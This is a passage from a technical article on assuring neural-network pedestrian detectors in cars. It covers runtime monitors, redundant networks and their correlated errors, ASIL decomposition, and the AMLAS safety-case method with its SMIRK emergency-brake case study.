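The developer also needs to know the rate of false alarms and the longest time from an error to the completed reaction, and needs proof that the reaction is safe from every state in which the monitor can trigger it. If control returns to the network afterwards, the developer also needs to test the conditions for returning it, as on the pendulum.

Retraining the network can also make a monitor useless. For example, the behaviour monitor in the runway experiment stores ranges of values from inside one trained network. After retraining, the same values can mean something else, so the developers have to rebuild the monitor before they can measure its coverage.

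## When do redundant networks give real protection, and at what cost?

A simple monitor can't reliably detect when a network has missed a pedestrian, but a second network might have detected that person. In a redundant design, several components, called channels, do the same job, and a simpler component combines their results. With two channels, a comparator checks whether the results agree. If they disagree, it can't identify which one is wrong, so it triggers a safe reaction. With three channels, a voter passes on the result that at least two share, so the function keeps working after one channel fails.

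The outputs of object-detection networks need a looser comparison than those of ordinary programs, because two networks rarely draw exactly the same box. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, match two boxes if they have the same label and their shared area is at least half of the area they cover together. A system can then accept objects reported by at least one network, by at least half of them, or by all of them. For pedestrian braking, accepting any network's report prevents the most misses, but the car also brakes for every network's false reports. Requiring all networks to agree prevents the most false braking, but the car then misses any pedestrian that even one network misses. A pair of networks can protect against misses or against false reports, but not fully against both unless the car has a milder reaction, such as slowing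 down, for cases where they disagree.

### Splitting a high integrity level

ISO 26262 lets developers split a safety requirement between independent elements, a method it calls ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. Each element must be able to fulfil the original requirement on its own, and the developers must show that no single cause can make both fail. The limits on random hardware failures stay at the original level. Under a similar rule in IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent SIL 2 elements can support a SIL 3 function.

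Replacing one SIL 3 component with two redundant SIL 2 components may not save money. *SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) uses several published estimates of how development cost rises with the SIL. By one estimate, a SIL 3 component costs 5.18 times as much as a component with no SIL, while two SIL 2 components together cost 4.50 times as much. By two others, the pair costs more than the single component, at 2.46 against 1.70 and 6 against 5. The better reason for splitting is that there may be no known way to develop a network to the higher level, but splitting works only if the two components are really independent.

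### Identical copies catch only hardware faults

Car microcontrollers have reached ASIL D with diverse lockstep, according to Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues in *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms*. In a typical lockstep design, two cores run the same program a few clock cycles apart, and a circuit compares their outputs. If radiation flips a bit in one core, the outputs differ. Because of the delay, a voltage dip that hits both cores at once disturbs a different step of the program in each.

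The high-performance graphics processors that run many networks lack such a mechanism. A carmaker can install two of them in lockstep, which doubles the hardware cost. It can also run the network twice on one processor, with enough difference between the runs that a single fault doesn't produce the same error in both. *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs* describes software for this.

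Neither option helps if the network has learned something wrong. If it misses a man in a dark coat under a bridge, an identical copy misses him too, so the comparator detects no disagreement. A third copy would make the same mistake.

Even models with some randomness in their output tend to repeat their errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six vision-language models each did the same path-following task three times. Agreement between a model's runs on which images it got right ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. When two runs failed on the same image, they gave exactly the same wrong answer in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

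### What a correlation of 0.1 does

Suppose two different networks each miss a pedestrian in 1 case out of 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss in 1 case out of a million. In general, the probability *P* that both miss is

*P* = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the miss rate of each network, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together.

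| Correlation | Both networks miss | Increase over independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | None |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | 101 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 times |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses about a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the two networks erred independently. When the first network misses someone, the second also misses that person about one time in ten. As a monitor, the second network would therefore have a coverage of about 90%, which is far too low for any SIL if the first makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours.

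A third network doesn't solve this problem, because a majority vote is wrong whenever at least two of the three networks miss the same person. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, that happens in between 1 in 9,900 and 1 in 3,300 cases, depending on how often all three miss together. The third channel keeps the function running after a failure, but the vote is wrong at least as often as any two of the networks are wrong together.

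The same calculation applies to false reports. If each network reports a nonexistent pedestrian in 1 image out of 1,000, again with a correlation of 0.1, the two disagree on about 1 image in 550. At 10 images a second, they would disagree about every 55 seconds on an empty road, and a car that braked each time would be unusable.

Errors can be correlated even if the networks have nothing in common. Suppose 1 image in 100 is hard, perhaps because the person stands in deep shadow. Each network misses the person in 1 in 10 of the hard images and in none of the others, so it misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if the networks fail randomly and independently on the hard images, both fail on 1 in 100 of them. That is 1 in 10,000 of all images, or a correlation of 0.1. Eckhardt and Lee published a theory of this kind for ordinary programs in 1985. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*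 (2026) summarizes it as saying that failures coincide because some inputs are hard for all programmers, however separately they work.

### A warning from ordinary software

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write, without communicating, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

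*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 test cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed, so the other 5,452 failed on an average of about 416 test cases each, more than the average single program. The benefit depended on which programs were in the group, so a developer can't use the average gain from redundancy to justify a particular combination.

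Gaps in the training data, like an ambiguous specification, can cause redundant neural networks to fail together. If image labellers left out everyone partly hidden behind a parked car, two networks trained on those labels may both learn to ignore such people, even if their designs have nothing in common.

### How much the errors of networks overlap

Nagao and Machida compared seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator. For each pair, they calculated the average share of objects that at least one detector got right and the share that both got right. The table converts some of these results into error rates, and its last column gives approximate values calculated from those rates.

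| Pair | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 23.2% | 0.7 |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% | 27.1% | 0.3 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 32.2% | 0.2 |

The two YOLO models belong to the same family and share most of their errors. Detectors with different designs share fewer, but even the best pair's errors have twice the correlation of those in the example above.

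Adding more detectors gives diminishing returns. Five detectors of different design were all wrong on 4.4% of objects, whereas independent errors at similar rates would coincide on less than 0.1%. The 4.4% is a best case, because it assumes a voting rule that picks the right answer whenever at least one detector has it, which no real rule can do. YOLOv8n alone scored 0.522 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Accepting objects that at least half the detectors reported raised the score to 0.609 with four detectors, but only to 0.559 with five.

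These detectors made errors on roughly one object in five, including false reports, so the correlations may not hold for networks good enough to use in a car. Some evidence suggests that better models share more of their errors. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten models that classify the ground in images with many wavelengths. Pairs of models shared 47% of their misclassified pixels on average, and pairs among the four strongest shared 54%. In one test, all ten models got the same 1,779 pixels wrong, almost all of them from two classes. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) also found shared errors in medical images. Every model misclassified the same 823 skin images, while chance would have produced about three at most.

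People are not completely independent of networks either. *LAION-C* (2025) measures error consistency, which is how much two observers agree, beyond chance, on which images they get right. If both err equally often, this equals the correlation above. Between people and various vision models, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. Those tests used deliberately distorted images, but they suggest that a driver is more likely than usual to overlook a pedestrian the network has missed.

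### One network, several altered images

Caro, Brando and Abella of the SAFEXPLAIN project looked for diversity without training a second network (*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities*, 2024). Their network processes altered copies of the image, and the alterations should change its calculations but not the correct answer. Conventional redundancy expects identical bits from both channels, but a detector can give slightly different boxes and scores that are all correct. They therefore compare what the outputs mean. Two results agree if, for example, both contain a person in about the same place with a sufficient score.

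*GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (Barcelona Supercomputing Center, 2024) describes a tool that runs the detector YOLOv4 two or three times on versions of the same image. One run might use the original, another a mirror image, and another a copy shifted five pixels to the right. The tool then reverses these changes in the output so that the bounding boxes line up, and merges the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum. It offers 17 alterations, including blur, noise and small rotations. The developers evaluated it on everyday photographs and road scenes. They could also inject a fault into a random operation of a random layer, either in one run or in all runs at once.

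Caro and colleagues claim that the method tolerates random hardware faults and model inaccuracies. The hardware claim is easier to accept because the altered images produce different numbers inside the network, so even a fault that occurs at the same point in every run is unlikely to cause the same wrong box in all of them.

For learned errors, the benefit depends on why the network misses someone. If a person's score falls just below the threshold, mirroring the image may raise it enough. If the training images contained no wheelchair users, the network will probably miss them in every copy. Nagao and Machida tested a related idea by running one detector on images from several cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart. The share of objects it got wrong in every view fell from 19.4% with one camera to 15.5% with two and 9.7% with five. Adding a detector of a different design to the single camera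 reduced the share to 9.6%, about the same as adding four cameras.

Running three copies takes roughly three times the computation. The tool can run them on one graphics processor, but full speed requires three parallel computing units. However, the developers train, document and maintain only one network. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* lists two follow-up papers from 2025, one on the efficiency of the scheme and one on using image alterations against adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an image to mislead the network.

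### Specialists that can decline to answer

Developers can also make redundant networks differ by training them on different data. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), two copies of a network each learned from half of 60,000 images. Together they classified 99.57% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.58% for networks trained on all the images. Splitting the data did not improve accuracy, because each network was weaker when trained on only half the images.

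*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) trains each new model on cases that were difficult for earlier ones. A second kind of network, the meta-classifier, estimates whether the first model will classify an image correctly. If the meta-classifier is more than 90% confident that it will, the first model answers. Otherwise the image goes to a second model, trained on images that the first meta-classifier rejected, and then, if necessary, to a third. If no meta-classifier is confident enough, the system gives no answer and triggers a safety measure, such as slowing down.

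Aldomà and colleagues tested the system on 12,630 images of German road signs. Declining to answer accounts for most of the improvement:

| System | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| First model with its meta-classifier | 52.7% | 5.5% | 41.7% |
| Three models, answers required | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Three models, may decline | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

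The second and third models let the system answer more often, but they didn't make it safer. Among the images it answered, the error rate was 9.5% with only the first model and 11% with all three. Only one model answers each image, so the system doesn't compare the models' answers. If a meta-classifier wrongly accepts its model's answer, nothing else catches the error.

The study used deliberately small, weak models because it was about the method. Good networks classify more than 99% of this dataset correctly, and it is unclear how well a meta-classifier would recognize the few errors they still make. The study doesn't report computing time. An easy image needs only one meta-classifier and one model, but a safety-critical system must reserve enough time for images that pass through all three stages. The meta-classifiers are also larger than the models they check.

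### Separate sensors with a shared fusion stage

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes redundancy inside a single large transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each kind of sensor has its own encoder, which converts the sensor's data into a list of numbers. A fusion stage combines these lists into one description of the scene, and decoders use this description to produce object boxes or driving commands. If the camera fails, the LiDAR encoder should still supply enough information. The paper compares the separate encoders to the independent elements of ASIL decomposition, and the fusion stage to a voter.

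They present this as a concept and report no experiments. The first comparison holds in part, because a dirty camera lens doesn't affect the LiDAR. The second, between the fusion stage and a voter, is much weaker. An engineer can specify a voter completely and test it for every combination of inputs, but the fusion stage is learned. It might have learned to ignore the LiDAR whenever the camera image looks clear, and then a correct LiDAR measurement wouldn't prevent a miss. An error in the fusion stage or a decoder also affects the result even if every encoder is correct.

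The proposed implementation weakens the separation further by projecting the LiDAR points onto the camera image and processing the combined data with one transformer. A calibration error between the two sensors would therefore corrupt the input before any independent channel exists. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work. Until someone verifies it, an assessor should count the encoders as protection against sensor failures but not as independent elements, and the fusion stage would have to meet the full ASIL.

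Another design keeps the channels separate until each has a complete result. Electronics360 describes a company that builds one model of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and LiDAR. A short program can compare two such models, and engineers can measure how often both miss the same pedestrian.

### Patterns compared by faults and hardware

Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's SafeDSE is a program that chooses safety patterns for a system and decides which processor core runs each component. The table simplifies part of its catalogue, which states what each pattern protects against. A "card" here is a group of cores that share power and clock, so one hardware fault can disable the whole card.

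| Pattern | Added components | Hardware separation | Faults covered | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker on the same core | One checker | None | Systematic | 1–2 |
| Checker on another core | One checker | Different core | Hardware | 1–2 |
| Diverse checker | One checker | Different card and processor type | Both | 1–2 |
| Pair with comparison | One full channel | Different card and processor type | Both | 3–4 |
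| Two pairs, one on standby | Three full channels | At least two cards | Hardware | 3–4 |
| Three versions with a voter | Two full channels and a voter | Three cards and three processor types | Both | 3–4 |

"Systematic" here covers only faults that differ between processor types, their development tools or algorithms. It excludes design faults of the application that recur in every implementation, such as a learned error in two copies of the same network. Developers could put the copies on different cards with different processors and satisfy every separation rule in the table, yet both copies could still miss the same pedestrian.

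The hardware cost also depends on where the components run. A second channel takes processor time and can make the system miss its deadline. If components with different SILs share a core, developers must build all of them to the highest SIL unless they can show that the components don't interfere. In nine benchmark cases, SafeDSE always found a workable design at the lowest cost by choosing the patterns and the placement of components together. No rule that fixed the patterns before placing the components did so in every case. The prices were illustrative, so the result supports choosing patterns and placement together but doesn't predict what a redundant pedestrian detector would cost.

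SafeDSE also generates a safety argument, in which 49% to 62% of the lowest-level claims cite an automatic check of the design. SafeDSE doesn't calculate failure rates or the share of faults that a checker detects, so developers need separate evidence for those.

### What an assessor can ask for

An assessor can start with everything the channels share and ask for evidence about each item. The table lists suggestions for two pedestrian detectors.

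| Possible common cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training images, labels or starting weights | The origin of each, and a count of joint errors on images that other people collected and labelled |
| Camera or image-preparation program | Separate sensors, or a shared part developed to the full integrity level |
| Processor, power supply or clock | Tests with faults injected into one channel and into both |
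| Hard scenes | Joint error rates for each condition, such as dusk, rain or partly hidden people |
| Comparator or voter | Development to the full integrity level |

The most informative number is the share of the first network's errors that the second repeats. If the second network correctly handles all of about 300 cases that the first gets wrong, the developers can claim with 95% confidence that it repeats fewer than 1% of the first network's errors. If the first network makes one error per 1,000 cases, finding 300 errors takes around 300,000 labelled cases. The claim holds only if the cases are independent and resemble those on the road, so consecutive images of the same person don't count as separate cases. Developers should also check whether both networks miss the same person for several images in a row.

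Some measures of redundancy can make a system look safer than it is. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines "redundancy effectiveness" as the fraction of the gain expected under independence that voting achieves. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1, the second network cuts the misses per million cases from 1,000 to 101, while an independent one would cut them to 1. By the same calculation, the pair achieves 90% of the expected gain, although joint misses are a hundred times as frequent as they would be with independent networks. An assessor should therefore ask for the joint error rate itself.

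Buying the networks from two suppliers is weak evidence that their errors are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with models that write and test software, points out that vendors train on overlapping public data and build on common base models. It recommends measuring the correlation between errors again after every update. With the pedestrian detectors, retraining both networks on the same new images may make each miss fewer people but increase the share of the remaining misses that coincide.

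## What evidence does each step of development owe, and how is it argued?

A pedestrian detector needs evidence of its own even if a monitor or a second network backs it up. Besides test results, an assessor needs evidence that the developers tested the right thing, on images that resemble real roads, and with the same network that runs in the car. This evidence comes from every step of development, and the developers use a safety case to explain how it fits together.

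### Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case links evidence to a claim through an argument. Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standardized diagram format. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". A "strategy" explains how a large claim breaks down into smaller ones, and a "context" states the conditions under which a claim holds. Engineers can also attach assumptions and justifications.

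The machine with the rotating blade under a hinged cover makes a small example:

- **Goal:** The blade cannot injure an operator who lifts the cover.
- **Context:** Operators lift the cover for cleaning, as the manual describes.
- **Strategy:** Argue separately that the machine detects the open cover and that it stops the blade in time.
- **First smaller goal:** The switch cuts the power when the cover rises by 5 mm. The solution is a test report for the switch.
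- **Second smaller goal:** The brake stops the blade within one second. The solution is a set of stopping times measured with worn brake pads.
- **Assumption:** Nobody has taped down the switch.

An assessor can question any of these elements. If operators in the factory routinely tape down the switch, the top claim is false even though both test reports are correct.

Argument patterns in GSN have placeholders in curly brackets, as in "{ML component} satisfies its allocated system safety requirements". The developer fills them in and attaches the project's own documents. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

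### AMLAS and its test case

Their paper is the journal account of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS divides the development of a network into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each. It is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they are installed. Developers work through the stages while they build the network and return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

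| Stage | Main claim | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements assigned to it in its environment | Descriptions of the environment, system and component; assigned requirements |
| 2. Requirements | The network's requirements are a valid translation of the assigned ones, and the network meets them | Network requirements; results of their validation |
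| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the network | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; record of how the team made them; validation results |
| 4. Learning | The development of the network is sufficient | Development log; trained network; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that its developers never used | Verification results; justification of the data |
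| 6. Deployment | The installed component still meets the assigned requirements | Deployment assumptions; description and check of the hardware and software; integration tests |

The 2025 version has 36 documents and other items, including the patterns and the completed arguments, which is two more than the 2021 version. Together they form a safety case for the network, which has to fit into the safety case for the whole vehicle.

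SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, has a complete public safety case of this kind. Markus Borg and colleagues present it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, following the 2021 version of AMLAS. They believe they were the first people other than the method's inventors to apply it in full, although the inventors gave them a workshop.

If SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a network with about 7.5 million weights checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few fixed rules also reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes all these checks, so the anomaly detector can prevent needless braking but can also make the car fail to brake for a real person.

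### Scoping: from the hazard to the component

The scoping pattern depends on an explicit assumption that the engineers of the whole system have identified the right safety requirements. If they overlooked a hazard, the car can be unsafe even if every later stage is carried out flawlessly.

Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case. SMIRK's operational design domain covers single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. The car drives at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. In a hazard workshop, the team rated missed pedestrians as more severe than needless braking, but needless braking as much harder for the driver to control.

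Scoping can also fail if a requirement loses its connection to the hazard. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the connection with a network that detects stop signs. Its developers would decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They would then estimate how many signs the car passes and how many frames it needs to recognize one. In the example, the network must detect a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, and may report a nonexistent sign in less than 1% of frames.

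The paper doesn't show the calculation behind these figures. If 95% is an average over all signs, a network could miss one sign in 20 in every frame. At 10 images a second, a 1% rate of false reports means one false report every ten seconds. The car would be safe only if later software combined the frames well, so the safety argument has to include that software.

### Requirements: from safety to numbers

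At the second stage, developers translate the assigned requirements into measurable properties of the network. AMLAS requires limits for both performance and robustness, where robustness means performing well when conditions vary within the operational design domain. The pattern then splits into two claims, that the network meets these limits and that the limits are a valid translation of the assigned requirements.

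SMIRK has six performance requirements, which apply when the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds:

- It detects pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It makes no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
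- It locates pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- It processes at least 10 images a second.

Only the fourth requirement covers runs of misses, which matter most for braking. The limit is loose, though, because a sequence in which the network misses the person five times counts the same as one with two misses.

Reviewers from the project's partner organizations checked the requirements separately, each from an assigned point of view, and then compared their findings. This review added requirements that SMIRK recognize pedestrians regardless of their size or appearance. But Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked it in a feasibility study and in simulated driving, which can show that SMIRK reaches 93% but not that 93% is safe enough. None of the six limits comes from a target rate of dangerous failures per hour.

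The stop-sign example has a different weakness. Paterson and colleagues combine its limits on misses, false reports and position into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90, so accurate positions could make up for missed signs. They acknowledge that a single number is rarely enough to define safe performance, and the developers would still have to show that the three original requirements hold.

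### Data: four properties and what they leave out

The data pattern has two main branches. In the first, developers argue that their data requirements are sufficient. In the second, they argue that the data meet those requirements, with separate evidence for four properties:

- **Relevance:** the data match the system and its surroundings.
- **Completeness:** the data cover all the conditions that matter.
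- **Accuracy:** the labels and measurements are right.
- **Balance:** each class has enough examples.

Completeness can require many images even when few features vary. The stop-sign example varies only six features, including rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four settings each. This gives 1,728 combinations, and the requirement calls for images of every combination that can occur.

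Developers can also meet a data requirement without solving the problem behind it. In the stop-sign example, images of some wildlife warning signs are rare, so the developers merge these signs into one class. This makes the data better balanced, but the network can no longer tell the signs apart, and someone has to show that the car doesn't need to distinguish them.

Borg and colleagues generated SMIRK's images in a simulator with eight human figures and five geometric shapes. Each figure moved through 616 scenarios that varied in speed, direction and distance. The team trained the network on two men, one woman and a cylinder. It reserved two other adults, a sphere and a cone for internal tests, and a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification. This is a much harder test than using random held-back images of the people in the training set.

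However, the split weakens the argument that the data are balanced. Four of the eight figures are men, three are women and one is a child, roughly in line with pedestrian deaths in Sweden, though with more women to reduce bias. These proportions apply to the whole collection, but under the AMLAS pattern the claim of balance must hold for each of the three datasets, and the training data contain no children.

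The simulator also limits what the network can learn to ignore. A real road has bushes, bins and animals, but the simulated road contains only what the developers put there. Borg and colleagues admit that their images without pedestrians have very little variety, and they consider it an open question how to write requirements for such images.

### Learning: why this network?

At the fourth stage, developers claim that the type of network, its settings and the training process are suitable. Most of the evidence is in a development log, where they record their choices and reasons. For example, developers who start from a network trained for a truck would have to explain why that training also suits a car. An assessor can use the log to check the reasoning, but a well-documented choice can still be wrong.

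A common mistake at this stage is tuning the network to one collection of images. The SMIRK team set the detection threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections within the limit of one per 1,000 validation images. On the internal test images, which contained unfamiliar shapes, the network made 4.2 false detections per 1,000. Only the anomaly detector brought the rate back below the limit, to 0.12.

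Developers also decide what counts as the best network. The software SMIRK's developers used normally gives most weight to how tightly a box fits, but they chose a simpler measure that accepts any box meeting the half-overlap rule Nagao and Machida used. A poorly placed box around a real pedestrian still counts as a false detection under this measure, although braking would be right, so a test report can't treat every false detection as needless braking.

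### Verification: SMIRK's results

AMLAS requires separate verification data, because developers who keep adjusting a network after each test gradually fit it to the test images. The verification data should also contain difficult cases. For SMIRK, engineers from a different company did the verification. They relied on tests, because Borg and colleagues considered formal proofs less mature for a network of this complexity.

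| Result on the verification images | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

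Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row shows a mismatch in the 2022 version of the safety case. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the test allows them in 3%. SMIRK's rate was 2.3%, so it passed the test without meeting the written requirement.

The anomaly detector greatly reduced false detections but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses happened within 50 metres, where there is the least time to brake. About 92% of them involved the construction worker, presumably because he looked different from the three people in the training images.

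Each figure went through the same scenarios, so the construction worker should appear in about a third of the images taken within 50 metres. On that basis, SMIRK missed him in about 8% of those images, above the 7% limit, even though its overall average was 3.2%. Borg and colleagues examined separate groups, but chose children for closer analysis as the most difficult group. Within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the child in only 0.81% of images.

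Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly in all later images. Wrongly rejecting a person once can therefore prevent the car from ever braking for them. An assessor would need to know how often this happens per encounter, but the verification results are given only per image and per short sequence.

### Deployment: from the trained network to the car

Developers repeat the verification tests on the hardware that will run the network, as in the second V of EASA's learning assurance. They also record their assumptions about the sensors, the software and the surroundings, and plan how to detect when one no longer holds.

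This monitoring has two parts. While the system runs, it checks whether the network still meets its safety requirements. Over a longer period, people check whether those requirements are still the right ones. Paterson and colleagues mention a system supporting prostate cancer diagnosis whose use revealed a hazard that its designers had not identified. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to go back to the hazard analysis.

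Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK in a simulator, where pedestrian, distance, speed and direction could be combined in 2,430 ways. They chose 25 scenarios that together covered every pair of settings, and added 13 with geometric shapes. They then repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and never for a shape.

In two of the 25 original scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had hardly slowed from 16 m/s when it hit them. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 m/s before the collision. The team counted both as passed because the criterion was that SMIRK started to brake. This is reasonable for judging the network, which detected both people immediately, but a safety case for the whole car would have to address the collisions.

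The tests also depend on the simulator, which gives all pedestrians the same radar signature and all geometric shapes another, much simpler one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real vehicle, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change the most.

### When does an explanation count as evidence?

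Researchers have developed many methods for explaining a network's outputs, such as heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the result. SMIRK's safety case uses none of these methods, because its networks "do not actively explain their outputs".

Explanations are most useful for debugging. Suppose a heat map suggests that the detector reacts to the gravel beside the road instead of to the person. The developers can remove the gravel from the image and run the network again. If the detection disappears, that test, rather than the heat map, is their evidence of a fault, and they know which images to collect.

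It is much harder to use explanations to show that a fault is absent. A thousand heat maps centred on pedestrians don't prove that the network will recognize the next pedestrian. The maps show which pixels mattered in those images, but not what rule the network applied. People also tend to accept a map that looks sensible.

An explanation can support a safety claim under stricter conditions. The developers first have to state the claim, such as "detections do not depend on the background". They then have to test it on a whole dataset, including the difficult groups, and show that the explanation method is reliable. For example, they could train a network to rely on a mark in the corner of each image and check whether the method reveals this reliance. Even then, it is often more convincing to place the same person in front of many backgrounds and count how often the network misses them.

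An explanation can also be part of the safety function if it helps a person decide whether to follow a system's advice. For example, a doctor might use one to reject an unsuitable dose. The evidence then has to come from a study of whether doctors reject more unsuitable doses when they see the explanations. An explanation cannot help in this way before an emergency stop, because the driver has no time to study a heat map.

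### Where AMLAS has been used

Besides SMIRK and the cancer system, Paterson and colleagues report two other applications, AI Clinician and a wildfire alert system. AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The hardest part was defining its scope and safety requirements, and doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe. The system uses reinforcement learning, which the 2025 account still lists among the kinds of learning for which AMLAS needs further work. The wildfire alert system has a complete safety argument about missed fires and false alarms.

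AMLAS has also contributed to guidance for defence and the English health service, and to the work on ISO/PAS 8800. Paterson and colleagues do not report a certificate based on an AMLAS safety case. They list three open questions: how to set precise measures for safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds, and how to keep the evidence valid throughout the system's life. SMIRK's borrowed 93% and its training data without children are examples of the first two.

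### Safety cases for systems that keep changing

AMLAS doesn't cover large language models. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose templates for these and other generative systems, including agents that act on their own. They argue that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing. With generative AI, developers may discover a new ability only after training.

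Their proposal sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types and combines them into reusable templates. It also includes four patterns for recurring problems:

- Developers discover risks through testing because they can't list them in advance.
- No reliable right answer exists, so developers compare the system with the people or system it would replace.
- The model changes after approval, so developers have to update the safety case.
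- Developers have to decide whether a measured risk is below an acceptable threshold.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the approach with an AI system that evaluates government tenders, which is very different from a safety function that stops a car. A frozen pedestrian detector also avoids some of the problems they describe, because it has one task, a stated operational design domain and images with known answers. But the pattern for changing models could help a carmaker whose supplier retrains the detector, and the comparison pattern resembles judging a car against a careful human driver.

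Such comparisons need caution. Lee and colleagues point out that the baseline system or people may never have been formally certified. If drivers often overlook people at dusk, a detector that does no worse than those drivers could still be unsafe at dusk.

### Can a well-filled template mislead?

The most direct criticism of argument patterns is that developers can fill in every box without enough evidence. SMIRK's safety case contains all 34 items required by the 2021 version of AMLAS, yet the mismatch in the limit on sequences and the high miss rate for the construction worker remain. Following the pattern led the team to produce the results that reveal both problems, but the team still had to judge those results themselves.

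One reply is to add confidence arguments, which explain why a piece of evidence deserves trust. For the verification results, such an argument would have to cover whether the images include enough kinds of people and whether the test uses the same limits as the requirements. Paterson and colleagues say these arguments may be appropriate for the context documents in the scoping stage, but leave them out of the pattern to keep it clear. Developers can fill in a confidence argument just as thoughtlessly, and one for every document would make the safety case unreadable. Confidence arguments are most useful for the few pieces of evidence that would do the most damage if wrong.

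Critics also object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because their authors start with the claim that the system is safe and then look for evidence to support it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review three years later, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

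To counter this bias, developers can write specific doubts beside each claim and try to prove them right. For SMIRK, one doubt might be that the anomaly detector rejects people whose clothes did not appear in training. Counting the rejections for each figure would have confirmed it. The developers could then add more varied clothing to the training data or change the detector, and repeat the verification with new figures. A doubt they couldn't resolve would stay in the safety case for the assessor to see.

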